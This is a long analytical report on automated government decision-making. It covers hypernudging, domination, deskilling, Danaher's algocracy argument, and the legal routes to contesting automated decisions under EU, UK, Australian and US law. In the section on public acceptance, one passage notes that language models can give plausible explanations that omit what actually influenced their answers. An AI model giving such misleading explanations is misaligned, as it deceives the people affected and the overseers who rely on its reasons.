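The legal scholar Karen Yeung argued in *"Hypernudge"* (2017) that large amounts of data make nudging much more powerful. An ordinary nudge, such as the placement of fruit in a canteen, is fixed and the same for everyone. A hypernudge uses data about one person to choose what to show her, then adjusts what she sees next based on her response and everyone else's behaviour. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) similarly considers the crucial feature of the software that connects people to be its ability to monitor their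 dealings with one another and intervene in real time.

Suppose a benefits agency wants fewer appeals. Its website tests several layouts and detects that one claimant tends to give up when the appeal button is below a long form, so it puts the button there for her. She still has every option, and nothing on the site is false. But the layout exploits a weakness she may not know she has, and it steers her away from an appeal she has good reason to make. The same technique could find the hour when she is most likely to read a reminder about the deadline. That would help her act on her own reasons, so Yeung's objection is much weaker there, provided she can find out about the reminders and turn them off.

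The strength of a hypernudge is uncertain. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) examined 126 trials by two American nudge units, covering about 23 million people. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the organisers wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. Most of the nudge units' interventions were ordinary letters and emails, so they show little about software that adapts to each person.

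Even such a weak effect could give the agency a good deal of power while reducing each person's autonomy only slightly. If a layout reduced appeals by 1.4 percentage points among a million people with grounds to appeal, it would prevent 14,000 appeals but barely change any one person's chance of appealing. Lazar argues that such power can be acceptable if it serves justified ends, follows legitimate procedures and belongs to someone with the authority to use it. The hidden button's purpose is enough to make it unacceptable. The reminder could still fail the procedural test if an engineer had introduced it without anyone's approval.

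### The kind master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argues that unchecked power is wrong even when its holder uses it well. His standard example is a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. The slave can do as he likes, but only as long as the master allows it. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit calls this domination: one party can interfere in another's choices at will, with nothing forcing it to respect the other's interests.

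Hong Kong officials have promised that their AI City Brain will not monitor individuals, but by Pettit's standard residents would also need enforceable limits, even if the present officials were ideal. The officials may be sincere, and residents may never suffer any interference. Yet if no court or legislature could stop a later government from breaking the promise, residents would depend on that government's goodwill.

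Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend a rival account of freedom, reply that the loss of freedom depends on how likely interference is. They see little loss if a kind master will almost certainly never interfere, and if he might, an ordinary account of freedom can already count that risk. Pettit's best answer is that dependence changes people's behaviour before anyone interferes. A woman who knows that the police can search records of her past journeys may stay away from a political meeting even if no officer ever looks.

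Thomas Simpson raises a different difficulty in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017). Any large enough group of citizens could overpower the rest, so if the ability to interfere is itself domination, nobody can be free of it. Domination is a more useful idea when treated as a matter of degree. Thousands of people would have to agree to oppress a minority, while one official with a remote command can act alone in a minute. Centralisation makes domination worse largely by reducing the number of people who have to agree.

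Pettit's account doesn't cover every harm from shared software. If five lenders use similar models that all reject a creditworthy applicant, she is shut out even though no one dominates her. Constitutional limits on power would not help her much.

### Skills that people stop using

People who hand over a decision may lose the ability to take it back, and there is now some direct evidence of this. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. The researchers compared examinations done without AI before and after its introduction. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, the figure was 22.4 per cent of 648 patients.

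A drop that large in so short a time is worrying, but the study was observational, and the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. Randomised experiments give firmer evidence about people who are still learning. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave some of nearly 1,000 secondary-school pupils in Turkey access to a chatbot while they practised mathematics. These pupils did 48 per cent better in practice than those without access, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without the chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss.

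Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar programming tool, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant did not finish the task significantly faster, and they averaged 50 per cent in a test afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who let it write all the code, but they chose how to use it, so part of that difference may be due to differences between the participants themselves.

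All three studies measured narrow technical skills over periods ranging from a single session to a few months. None tested whether people became worse at deciding how to live or how to vote. Many skills, such as navigating by the stars, can also be lost without much harm. The loss matters most when someone is supposed to check the machine. A caseworker who has approved software's recommendations for five years may no longer be able to recognise a bad one, and her right to overrule it then protects nobody. The experiments suggest a fairly easy precaution, which is to have staff decide some cases before they see the recommendation.

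### Danaher's argument about algocracy

Nothing so far shows that a government loses its legitimacy by using software. The philosopher John Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, gave the best-known argument that it can. He separates the worry that governments collect data secretly from the worry that nobody can understand how they use it. His argument is about understanding, and he modelled it on an argument about experts by the American philosopher David Estlund:

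1. Some results of public decisions are better than others, whatever procedure produces them, and legitimacy depends on reaching them.
2. In any society, some people know better than others how to reach them.
3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people hold all or most of the power.
4. Procedures are therefore more likely to be legitimate when experts rule.

Estlund set out this argument in order to resist its conclusion. He held that a government must justify its procedures to people with reasons they can understand, and experts may be unable to supply those. They may not know how they reach their judgements, or they may know but be unable to explain it to anyone else. Danaher sees the same danger when people defer to algorithms because they give better results:

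1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for people to do either.
3. Growing reliance on algorithms therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses. Software assigns each item to wherever there is space, so a book may sit beside a kettle. This wastes less room than sorting goods by type, but workers can't find anything unless the software gives them a route. They know what the system is for but can't follow how it works, and Danaher fears that citizens will end up in the same position.

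He thinks governments owe citizens an account of the factors their software uses, in enough detail to criticise them, though citizens need not understand every line of code. If software picks people for a tax audit, for example, it isn't enough to tell them that its purpose is to find likely evaders. He gives three reasons why governments will find this hard: laws protect trade secrets and official methods, it is often impossible to get reasons from systems that learn from data, and each program depends on many others.

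The systems in this report mostly support the first of these reasons. Robodebt's averaging and the simple rules in the Xinjiang app were easy to understand, but the authorities did not explain them to the people they affected. Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck was designed to show staff how each factor changed a score. The second premise is therefore true of many governments' practice, but so far at least as much because of secrecy as because of complexity. This diagnosis is more hopeful than Danaher's, because a government can choose to end secrecy.

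The first premise is demanding, since hardly anyone understands a whole tax code and most people take part in writing it only by voting. Danaher accepts that people already depend on experts, but he sees this as a compromise people should try to improve on. He expects data-mining to make the dependence worse.

### Resisting and accommodating

Danaher nevertheless doubts that people should resist algorithms by dismantling them. Resistance might fail because the technology is everywhere and often hard to notice. If it succeeded, people could lose major benefits. Algorithms help electricity grids use renewable power and help understaffed tax offices find evasion. They may also be fairer than officials with unconscious prejudices, although he notes that programmers can build the same prejudices into code.

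He is hardly more optimistic about keeping the algorithms and giving people a role alongside them. Human reviewers can't assess a system they don't understand, and if only specialists understand it, the result is again Estlund's rule by experts. Drugs or implants would have to improve people's thinking enormously before anyone could follow a model with billions of components. Citizens could use their own cameras and recorders to watch the authorities, but the recordings wouldn't explain how the algorithms work.

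Danaher's remaining suggestion is to give everyone an algorithm of their own, as an assistant or even as part of their body. But he objects that ordinary people lack the data that governments and companies have, and would rely on others to design their assistants. He also worries that people would defer to these assistants. His example is chess, in which the best teams of people and computers were often those whose people deferred more to the computer.

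This part of the paper has aged most. Millions of people now have a chatbot that can explain an official letter and draft a reply, so assistants are no longer affordable only to the wealthy. But a chatbot can't explain a score whose inputs the agency keeps secret, and the agency may be using a model from the chatbot's supplier. Danaher's fear of deference also looks better founded now, since chess programs are so good that a human partner adds very little.

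Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, suggest a form of public participation that Danaher did not consider. People would be involved while a system is being designed, starting with whether to build it at all. They could then have a say in which data it uses and how it balances accuracy against fairness or cost. A claimant can have an opinion on whether a model should use her nationality without following its calculations.

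Under this proposal, citizens would help set the rule rather than take part in each decision, as they usually do in a democracy. It would not give a claimant the reasons her claim was refused. The proposal is also a mathematical framework that includes no trial of any procedure, and methods of combining votes face problems such as the three districts' circular preferences about traffic lights.

### Does opacity matter in itself?

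Volkov (2025) gives a more basic reply to Danaher's argument in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*. He argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of the government's obligations to the public. An algorithm does not seem to have such obligations in the relevant sense, so Volkov concludes that the standards used to judge human rulers apply to it with less force. He infers that critics of rule by algorithm need another argument, not that such rule would be legitimate.

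Few people would call a city illegitimate because they couldn't understand the software that plans its snow-clearing routes. But if the city uses equally obscure software to refuse someone housing, they can't point out a mistake in their file, and the city has failed in its duty to hear them.

The second half matters less for the systems that exist now. A ministry keeps its duties when it buys software, just as it does when it hires a contractor. It can be at fault for choosing to use an opaque model, even if the model can't be at fault. Volkov's reply would matter much more if software governed with no institution behind it. But that situation may provide the argument he asks for, because people would then live under decisions for which nobody owed them anything.

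### Officials are opaque too

Automated government should be compared with the governments people actually have. United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* points out that bias, rules of thumb and complexity have always made institutions opaque, so AI replaces one form of opacity with another. Danaher, Hogan and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic governance*, likewise describe automated government as part of a long trend. Sociologists have compared bureaucracies to machines since Max Weber did so a century ago, and Danaher and colleagues think today's systems differ largely in speed and scale.

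Officials can also be very inconsistent. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that Colombians seeking asylum at one immigration court in Miami had a 5 per cent chance of success with one judge and an 88 per cent chance with another. Each judge could give reasons for each decision, but an applicant could not have learned from those reasons how much the outcome depended on who heard her case.

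Software would at least treat identical files identically. An auditor can also rerun a case with one fact changed, such as the applicant's nationality, and see whether the decision changes. Nobody can test a judge this way, because the judge would remember the case, so even a model that no one fully understands can be easier to examine than a person.

But consistency is valuable only if the common standard is a good one. If the court in Miami had replaced its judges with a model that matched the strictest of them, outcomes would no longer have depended on the choice of judge, but almost every Colombian would have lost. Human officials also belong to a profession that argues about its rules. *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* contends that public decisions come to reflect public interests through this kind of shared practice, and that an opaque model can't properly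 take part in it. A judge's odd interpretation of the law can start a dispute that leads to a better interpretation, but a score without reasons contains no reasoning for other judges to dispute. The article acknowledges that privatisation arguably detaches decisions from the public too.

### What people accept

In an experiment, Starke and Lünich (2020) asked 572 people to judge different ways of making political decisions in the European Union. Participants considered existing arrangements the most democratic, but rated the process and results just as highly when politicians and AI decided together. They tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate.

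People seem to care how they are treated as well as whether a machine makes the decision. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that Americans considered human judges fairer than AI judges, but the gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision people could interpret. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), Grimmelikhuijsen used two cases, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the decision increased trust more than opening the algorithm to inspection did, though the effects varied between cases.

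In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (2022), Martin and Waldman studied decisions by companies. Notices and impact assessments generally did not make the decisions seem more legitimate, but a right of appeal helped when the outcome was bad. Neither an appeal nor a good outcome made up for using an arbitrary or morally dubious factor, such as the day of the week or race.

These participants judged short descriptions with nothing at stake for themselves, mostly before chatbots became common, so opinions may have changed. Even perfect surveys would measure something different from what Danaher and Estlund are arguing about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a state has *de facto* authority if it keeps order and people generally obey it because many of them believe it has the right to rule. But people can be wrong about whether it has that right.

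People who approve of automated decisions may be wrong because they have been misled. Experiments show that explanations increase trust, but language models can give plausible explanations that leave out what influenced their answers. An agency could therefore raise its approval with false reasons as well as true ones.

Approval of a system can also come mainly from people it leaves alone. The fraud software in the earlier example flagged 67,000 of a million claimants, most of them wrongly. A survey of every claimant could show 93 per cent approval even if all 67,000 objected.

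Public acceptance still matters to some extent. Flórez Rojas (2025), in *Algocracy in the Judiciary*, argues that legal legitimacy depends on both normative correctness and the social acceptance that comes from trust. A court that nobody trusts will struggle to do its work, however good its judgments are. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* offers a more suitable test of normative correctness than a survey. It argues that citizens can't be expected to abide by an algorithm if they could reasonably reject the standards behind it. A claimant who had worked half the year could reasonably reject Robodebt's assumption that she had worked all of it, whatever most Australians thought of the scheme.

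## How can a person contest an automated decision?

A claimant may have every reason to reject the rule behind a decision, but she still has to get the decision changed. For that she needs six things:

1. Notice that someone has made a decision about her, and that software took part in it.
2. A reason specific enough to answer.
3. Access to the data behind the decision.
4. A reviewer with the power to change the result.
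5. Protection from the decision while she waits.
6. Correction of the mistake in every database it has reached.

### One wrong digit

Suppose a payroll clerk mistypes one digit of a worker's national identity number. The tax office then records the worker's wages of €1,400 a month under the number of a woman who has no job and receives housing benefit. The benefits office's software checks its claimants against the tax records, finds the wages and stops her payments.

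She gets a letter that gives the reason as "income above the limit". She guesses that the office has miscounted her savings, so she sends bank statements, which don't help. If the letter had named the employer and the month, or if she had been able to see the tax record, she could have replied the same day and said she had never worked there.

Her appeal then has to reach an official who can telephone the employer and set the tax record aside. An official who can only run the software again will get the same answer, because the record hasn't changed.

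If her payments stay stopped while she appeals, she may fall behind on her rent, and her landlord may report the arrears to a credit agency. The tax office can later move the wages to the right person, and the benefits office can pay her what it owes. But a check for errors won't remove the credit agency's record, because she did miss the rent. Continuing her payments during the appeal would prevent this harm, which is very hard to correct.

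A challenge can fail at any of the six steps. Even if each step works 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all six will work only about 53 per cent of the time (0.9⁶), so nearly half of valid challenges would fail.

### What European law gives her

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most of these steps. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to get a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

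Article 15 lets her ask for a copy of her data. If the decision falls under Article 22, she can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Other articles let her have mistakes corrected and limit how the organisation uses disputed data while it checks them. An organisation that corrects a record must tell everyone it gave the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, so the tax office would normally have to tell the benefits office about the correction. None of these articles guarantees that her payments continue while she waits, and national law can restrict several of them.

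The word "solely" in Article 22 leaves a gap. An organisation might avoid the rule by having an official approve whatever the software recommends, or two companies might share a decision so that neither appears to have made it automatically.

### When a score is a decision

The EU's highest court considered the second possibility in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. A bank that relies on such a score generally can't explain it either, because it doesn't have the information.

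In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU held that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The judges reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, companies could avoid Article 22 and the applicant would have nobody to ask for an explanation. They also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, so it applies without a person having to invoke it.

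Being able to challenge a score at its source matters a great deal when one company's output determines what many others do. If five lenders rely on one agency's score, a rejected applicant can challenge that score instead of contesting five refusals. The same reasoning could cover a hiring platform such as pymetrics if European employers nearly always followed its recommendations. It fits less well when lenders buy a model and run it themselves, because the supplier then doesn't score the applicants.

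The ruling also leaves open how strongly a lender must rely on a score. The judges took their description of the banks' behaviour from the German court (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A lender that follows the score in 70 per cent of cases might claim that it uses its own judgement, and an applicant would need the lender's records to show otherwise.

### An explanation for a €10 contract

Another case settled what kind of explanation a company must give. An Austrian mobile operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given some personal data "equal weighting" and refused to say more, citing trade secrecy. According to the Austrian court that later referred the case, the information she received suggested that she was creditworthy.

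In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU confirmed that a person subject to an automated decision has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The person must be able to understand the explanation and use it to contest the decision, so a complicated formula or a long description of every step isn't enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how different data would have changed the result.

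Suppose a company starts every applicant at 40 points, adds 5 for each year at the same address, subtracts 20 for each missed payment and requires 50. A woman with four years at her address and one missed payment scores

40 + (5 × 4) − 20 = 40

The company could tell her that she would have passed without the missed payment on her record, or after two more years at the address. If the missed payment belongs to someone else, she then knows what to dispute without needing the formula.

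This kind of explanation is less reliable when a decision uses hundreds of factors, because thousands of different changes might have altered the result and the company chooses which to mention. The company could truthfully tell her that she would have passed if she were ten years older, and leave out the entry she could have corrected. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted her to receive much more, including the formula, the value assigned to each of her characteristics, and other people's scores from the surrounding year. She could then have checked whether the explanation was true, which she couldn't do with a short summary.

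The judges also ruled that if a company claims an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must hand the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. A country can't make a general rule that excludes trade secrets from disclosure, as Austrian law had done.

The woman had already won in October 2019, when an Austrian court found that the company had broken the law. The company gave her nothing more, and the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling. She went back to court, which referred questions to the European judges in 2022, and they answered in February 2025. Other applicants can now rely on that judgment, but it came more than five years after her first win, and few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for that long.

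### AI that only advises

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further than the GDPR by giving people a right to an explanation when an organisation makes a decision "on the basis of" certain high-risk AI systems, even if a person had the final say. The right applies only if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 does not itself create a right of appeal.

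It is unclear when this right begins. A 2026 law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules on classifying high-risk systems and on what their makers and users must do. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment, policing and access to essential services. The Act as a whole became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and Article 86 isn't in the postponed chapter, so it seems to have applied since then. But it covers only high-risk systems, and a company could argue that no system officially has that status until the classification rules apply.

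The Act also requires organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or assist a decision about them. According to Digital Policy Alert, the agreement of May 2026 set a fixed date for this duty, which is in Article 26(11). The duty belongs to the postponed chapter, so it starts in December 2027 for the systems just described. Even if people already have a right to an explanation, many won't know that they have anything to ask about.

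Article 22 of the GDPR may change as well. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it to list the circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed. Under the new wording, a company could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would replace a prohibition with something weaker. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft from the member states later dropped the change. The change can take effect only if the member states and the European Parliament agree on it.

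### Britain and Australia

Britain has already made a similar change through its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection rules took effect in February 2026. The Act generally lets organisations automate significant decisions if they provide safeguards. Organisations must give people information about the decision and let them respond, get human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions still apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

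The Act treats a decision as automated if it involved no "meaningful human involvement", so an organisation shouldn't be able to avoid the rules by having an official approve everything without looking. But the change moves more of the work to the person affected. An organisation subject to a prohibition has to find an exception before it automates a decision, whereas the British approach usually lets it go ahead, and a mistake may remain until somebody complains.

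Australia has been slower to legislate. The Robodebt inquiry recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, and the Attorney-General's Department began consulting on one in November 2024. From 10 December 2026, a separate change to privacy law requires organisations to describe in their privacy policies how they use personal information in significant automated decisions. This notice is only general, so a claimant could read the policy without learning that software had refused her application.

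Planned changes could also weaken appeals. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that software would set support budgets in the national disability insurance scheme, that staff would have no discretion to change them, and that the appeals tribunal would lose its power to alter them. As with the aged-care tool, people could complain, but whoever heard the complaint couldn't give them what they asked for.

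### A hearing before the money stops

American law has an older and in some ways stronger protection. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York had to offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stopped their payments. The state already offered a hearing afterwards, but the judges recognised that an eligible person might have nothing to live on while waiting for it. Recipients were entitled to notice with reasons, a chance to speak and to question witnesses against them, and an impartial decision-maker who relied on the evidence from the hearing.

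An appeal can succeed too late to help the person who made it. The Contrarian describes a case from Indiana in which an automated system cut off Omega Young, who had cancer, because she missed an appointment while she was in hospital. She won her appeal the day after she died.

The Supreme Court limited the principle in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), ruling that the government could stop disability benefits before holding a full hearing. Courts now weigh three things: what the person could lose, the risk of error under the existing procedure and how much another safeguard would reduce it, and what that safeguard would cost the government. Software errors are relevant to the second. If an agency's own tests show that a particular kind of result is often wrong, the agency will struggle to argue that checking those results before acting on them would add little.

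The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, a more specific law, would have helped the woman with the wrong wage record if she had been American. It covers many comparisons of federal records for benefit programmes. An agency generally can't reduce or stop someone's payments because of such a comparison until it has independently verified the information, told them what it found and given them 30 days to respond, or a different period if the programme's own rules set one.

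This is nearly the opposite of Robodebt, which treated a mismatch as proof. But the Act has exceptions, including one that lets an agency's data board waive verification for some kinds of information it considers very reliable. It also doesn't cover every way agencies share data. The Contrarian's column argues that the federal protections are sound as written but hardly ever enforced, because someone has to sue and the people who lose benefits are least able to. This explanation is plausible, but the column offers no figures on enforcement.

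### Two home-care formulas

Idaho and Arkansas both used formulas to decide how much help disabled people received at home. People in both states challenged the formulas in court and won, on different grounds.

Idaho used a formula to set individual budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When some budgets fell sharply, the state didn't explain why and claimed the formula was a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued in 2012, and the case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, grew to cover about 4,000 people. Its lawyers obtained the formula and found that the state had discarded most of its historical records because of errors, then built the formula from what remained. While the case continued, the court stopped the state from cutting budgets if its notices didn't properly explain the reductions. In 2016 the court ruled that the way the state set budgets violated due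 process, the constitutional right to fair procedure.

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgement to decide how many hours of care each person received. The state then began to use an algorithm that sorted people into groups, and it cut the care of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32. During a lawsuit over the algorithm, legal aid lawyer Kevin De Liban discovered that the software did not account properly for cerebral palsy. In 2018 a state judge barred the use of the algorithm because officials had adopted it without giving the public proper notice and a chance to comment.

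The Arkansas ruling was easier for the state to get around, because a state can repeat the procedure correctly and adopt much the same formula. Arkansas introduced another assessment system in 2019. A ruling that a formula is unreliable requires more evidence, but the state then has to build a better formula. Neither ruling established how many hours any particular person needed, which courts are poorly equipped to decide.

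Both cases depended on lawyers who could examine the software. An individual appeal might have restored Dobbs's hours without anyone discovering that the same fault affected other people with her condition.

### Medicare's paid reviewers

Since 1 January 2026, Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has used AI to help screen certain treatments in six states. The screening programme, WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), covers treatments that the government considers prone to overuse, such as some skin substitutes and nerve stimulators. Doctors can ask for approval in advance, or treat the patient and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays.

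The companies that review Medicare coverage requests receive a share of the money that Medicare saves. Medicare has promised that a licensed clinician, not a machine, will make every decision to refuse coverage, but the clinician still works for a company that can earn more from a refusal. The company would have a reason to refuse carefully if it lost its fee and paid a penalty whenever an appeal succeeded.

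Formal appeals also come late in the process. If a reviewer turns down a request for advance approval, the doctor can resubmit it with more evidence as often as necessary. But a formal appeal is normally possible only after the patient has had the treatment and Medicare has refused the claim. A patient who can't risk the bill may give up before then, and her case won't appear in the appeal statistics.

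The digital rights organisation EFF argues in *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026) that people must be able to interpret, explain and audit government systems used for important decisions. It has sued for information about Medicare's AI experiment. Without records of how often clinicians depart from the software's recommendations, outsiders can't tell whether the promised human decision is more than a formality.

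### Public lists of government AI

Many governments now publish lists of the AI systems they use. Canada released its first federal register in November 2025, covering 409 systems in 42 departments and agencies. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed every entry and found that 86 per cent of the systems were for internal use. It also found that the register described the systems' technical capabilities much better than the training, discretion and uncertainty involved in using them. The paper concluded that the register let people see the systems without giving them a way to contest them.

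A claimant can learn from such a register that a department uses a system, what the system is for and who built it, but not whether it affected her own case. The information could still help a journalist or a lawyer choose what to investigate.

Besides the register, Canada has a 2019 government directive that requires departments to assess the impact of automated decision systems before using them and to tell people how to challenge the decisions. Das and colleagues studied how the register describes the systems, not how officials use them or handle complaints, so their conclusion is a stronger criticism of the register than of the Canadian government as a whole. Linking each entry to the relevant appeal form would be an easy improvement.

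In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) look at whole sets of rules and ask who can invoke each one. They distinguish a duty that an agency owes to its superiors from a right that an affected person can use. Their test has four questions: who is affected, which harms does anyone track, where can a person complain, and who has the authority to correct the result?

One study looked mainly at North Carolina, using 49 documents from 19 states and interviews with nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council. North Carolina requires its agencies to keep inventories of their AI systems and to notify people whom those systems may affect. But the document that requires the notice also states that it creates no right anyone can enforce against the state. If an agency forgets to send the notice, its managers can complain, but the person who should have received it can't.

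In July 2026 the state published a plan to add more protections. It recommends telling people about AI in benefits decisions by March 2027 and appointing staff by December 2027 to hear their concerns. One council member told Gaikwad and colleagues, "The strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates." They found no law, budget or contract that would turn the plan's recommendations into rights.

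Benefit applicants in North Carolina can use the ordinary appeals process, which starts with a county hearing and continues to a state hearing and then the courts. A judge can overturn a wrong decision whether or not software caused it. But applicants have no reliable way to learn that software was involved, so they have little reason to ask about it.

Part of the reason is that a governor can order agencies to make lists, but a new right to sue needs a vote in the legislature. Council members also said agencies were short of staff. These reasons are believable, but they come from people who helped write the plan, and the study covers only one state in detail.

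Governments can also withdraw rights they have granted. In 2024, US federal rules required agencies to offer notice, a chance to opt out, human review and an appeal. The rules that replaced them in April 2025 kept human oversight and appeals but removed the notice and the opt-out, as Gaikwad and colleagues report. Colorado passed a law in 2024 guaranteeing notice, explanation and human review in several areas, then replaced it in May 2026. The Contrarian's column attributes the change to a lawsuit that the US Justice Department joined in April 2026. The lawsuit may have contributed, but Colorado's politicians had been arguing over the law since it passed and had already delayed it once.

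### Who appeals, and who gives up

Few governments publish how many people contest automated decisions. Some of the best figures on appeals come from American health insurance, although they combine human and automated refusals. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that private insurers in the Medicare Advantage programme refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7 per cent of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7 per cent of the appealed refusals.

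About 306,000 refusals (9.6 per cent of the total) were therefore overturned, while more than 2.8 million went unchallenged. This evidence doesn't support a claim by insurers that over 90 per cent of their refusals were correct, or one by critics that 82 per cent were wrong. People are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, and some appeals succeed because a doctor adds missing information. If even one in five of the unchallenged refusals was wrong, that would be about 565,000 mistakes, many more than the appeals corrected.

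Many people don't appeal because they don't know they can. In a 2023 KFF survey, about seven in ten people whose insurer had denied a claim didn't know they had a right to appeal, and 85 per cent had not filed a formal appeal. Others try without success. In December 2022 Robert Austin was living in his car in El Paso with his young daughter after Texas wrongly denied them food and medical assistance. According to The Contrarian, he called repeatedly without reaching anyone who could explain the decision. Legal aid lawyers traced the denial to the state's automated eligibility system, which had been wrongly refusing thousands of people.

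Even someone who knows her rights may sensibly decide not to use them. An appeal is worthwhile to her only if

pV > c

where p is her chance of winning, V is what she would gain and c is what the appeal costs her in money, time and worry. If an agency wrongly takes €60 from her and an appeal would cost her a day's wages of €90, she will let it go even if she is certain to win. If the agency does the same to 100,000 people, it keeps €6 million and may receive hardly any complaints.

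A low number of appeals is poor evidence that a system works well, because some people are too ill, busy or frightened to complain. An agency could learn more by having staff thoroughly check a random sample of refusals for mistakes, including refusals nobody has contested. This would be especially valuable for programmes that serve poor people. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) cites estimates that AI systems make decisions affecting tens of millions of low-income Americans.

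### Changing the whole system

People can also challenge the system that produced a decision. The main methods differ in who has to act and how much each can change.

| Method | Who starts it | What it can achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual appeal | The affected person | A new decision in one case | Leaves the rule in place |
| Audit | An agency, regulator or outside researcher | Evidence of errors across many cases | Often can't compel anyone to correct them |
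| Collective action | A group, union or campaign | Compensation or a change of policy | Needs organisation, money or publicity |
| Court order against a system | Claimants with legal standing | An end to its use, sometimes for everyone | Usually slow, and a government may build a replacement |

A person can win an appeal against an automated decision without stopping the system from treating other people the same way. In 2017 a member of Australia's appeals tribunal ruled in several cases that Robodebt had no proper legal basis for the debts. The department did not challenge the rulings in court, so no judge considered the scheme as a whole. The department kept issuing debts to other people for more than two years.

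Audits can find problems that no single claimant could see, such as a higher error rate for foreign citizens. But somebody has to act on the results, as Amsterdam did when it withdrew SlimmeCheck. New York City requires bias audits of some hiring software. Gaikwad and colleagues cite research which found that the city's rules set a procedure for companies but relied on other mechanisms to correct problems.

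Publicity can work faster than any formal remedy. In August 2020, after schools had closed because of Covid-19, an algorithm lowered many English pupils' exam grades below their teachers' predictions. Pupils protested, and the government withdrew the results within days. The pupils had unusual advantages, since hundreds of thousands of them received their grades on the same morning and the government could use the teachers' predictions instead. People who lose benefits one at a time, over several years, may never learn that others have too.

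*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines that protest and 42 other challenges to AI by individuals, campaigns, workers and regulators. Institutions commonly denied responsibility or harm, defended the algorithm, avoided scrutiny, restricted people's ability to complain, or delayed and made small concessions. SCHUFA's reply that its clients made the decisions would fit the pattern of denying responsibility, and its appeal to trade secrecy would fit that of avoiding scrutiny. Success was often partial or reversible. Even regulators sometimes failed, as when the face-recognition company Clearview AI did not pay European fines and had no assets in the EU for them to seize.

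Pi and colleagues advise people contesting an automated decision to record harms early, find out which companies supplied the system, and base complaints on procedural rights as well as technical faults. They also recommend keeping up the pressure after a victory, because an institution may not keep its promises. The advice is sensible, but the study can't show how often each tactic works, because it draws on well-documented cases and so leaves out most of the people who complained and heard nothing.

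Court orders can have the widest effect because they can end the use of a whole system. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, which linked records on matters such as work, debts, housing and benefits to identify possible fraudsters. Civil society groups, a trade union and two well-known writers brought the case. The judges found that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because the government had kept the risk model secret. The claimants didn't have to prove that the system had wrongly accused any of them.

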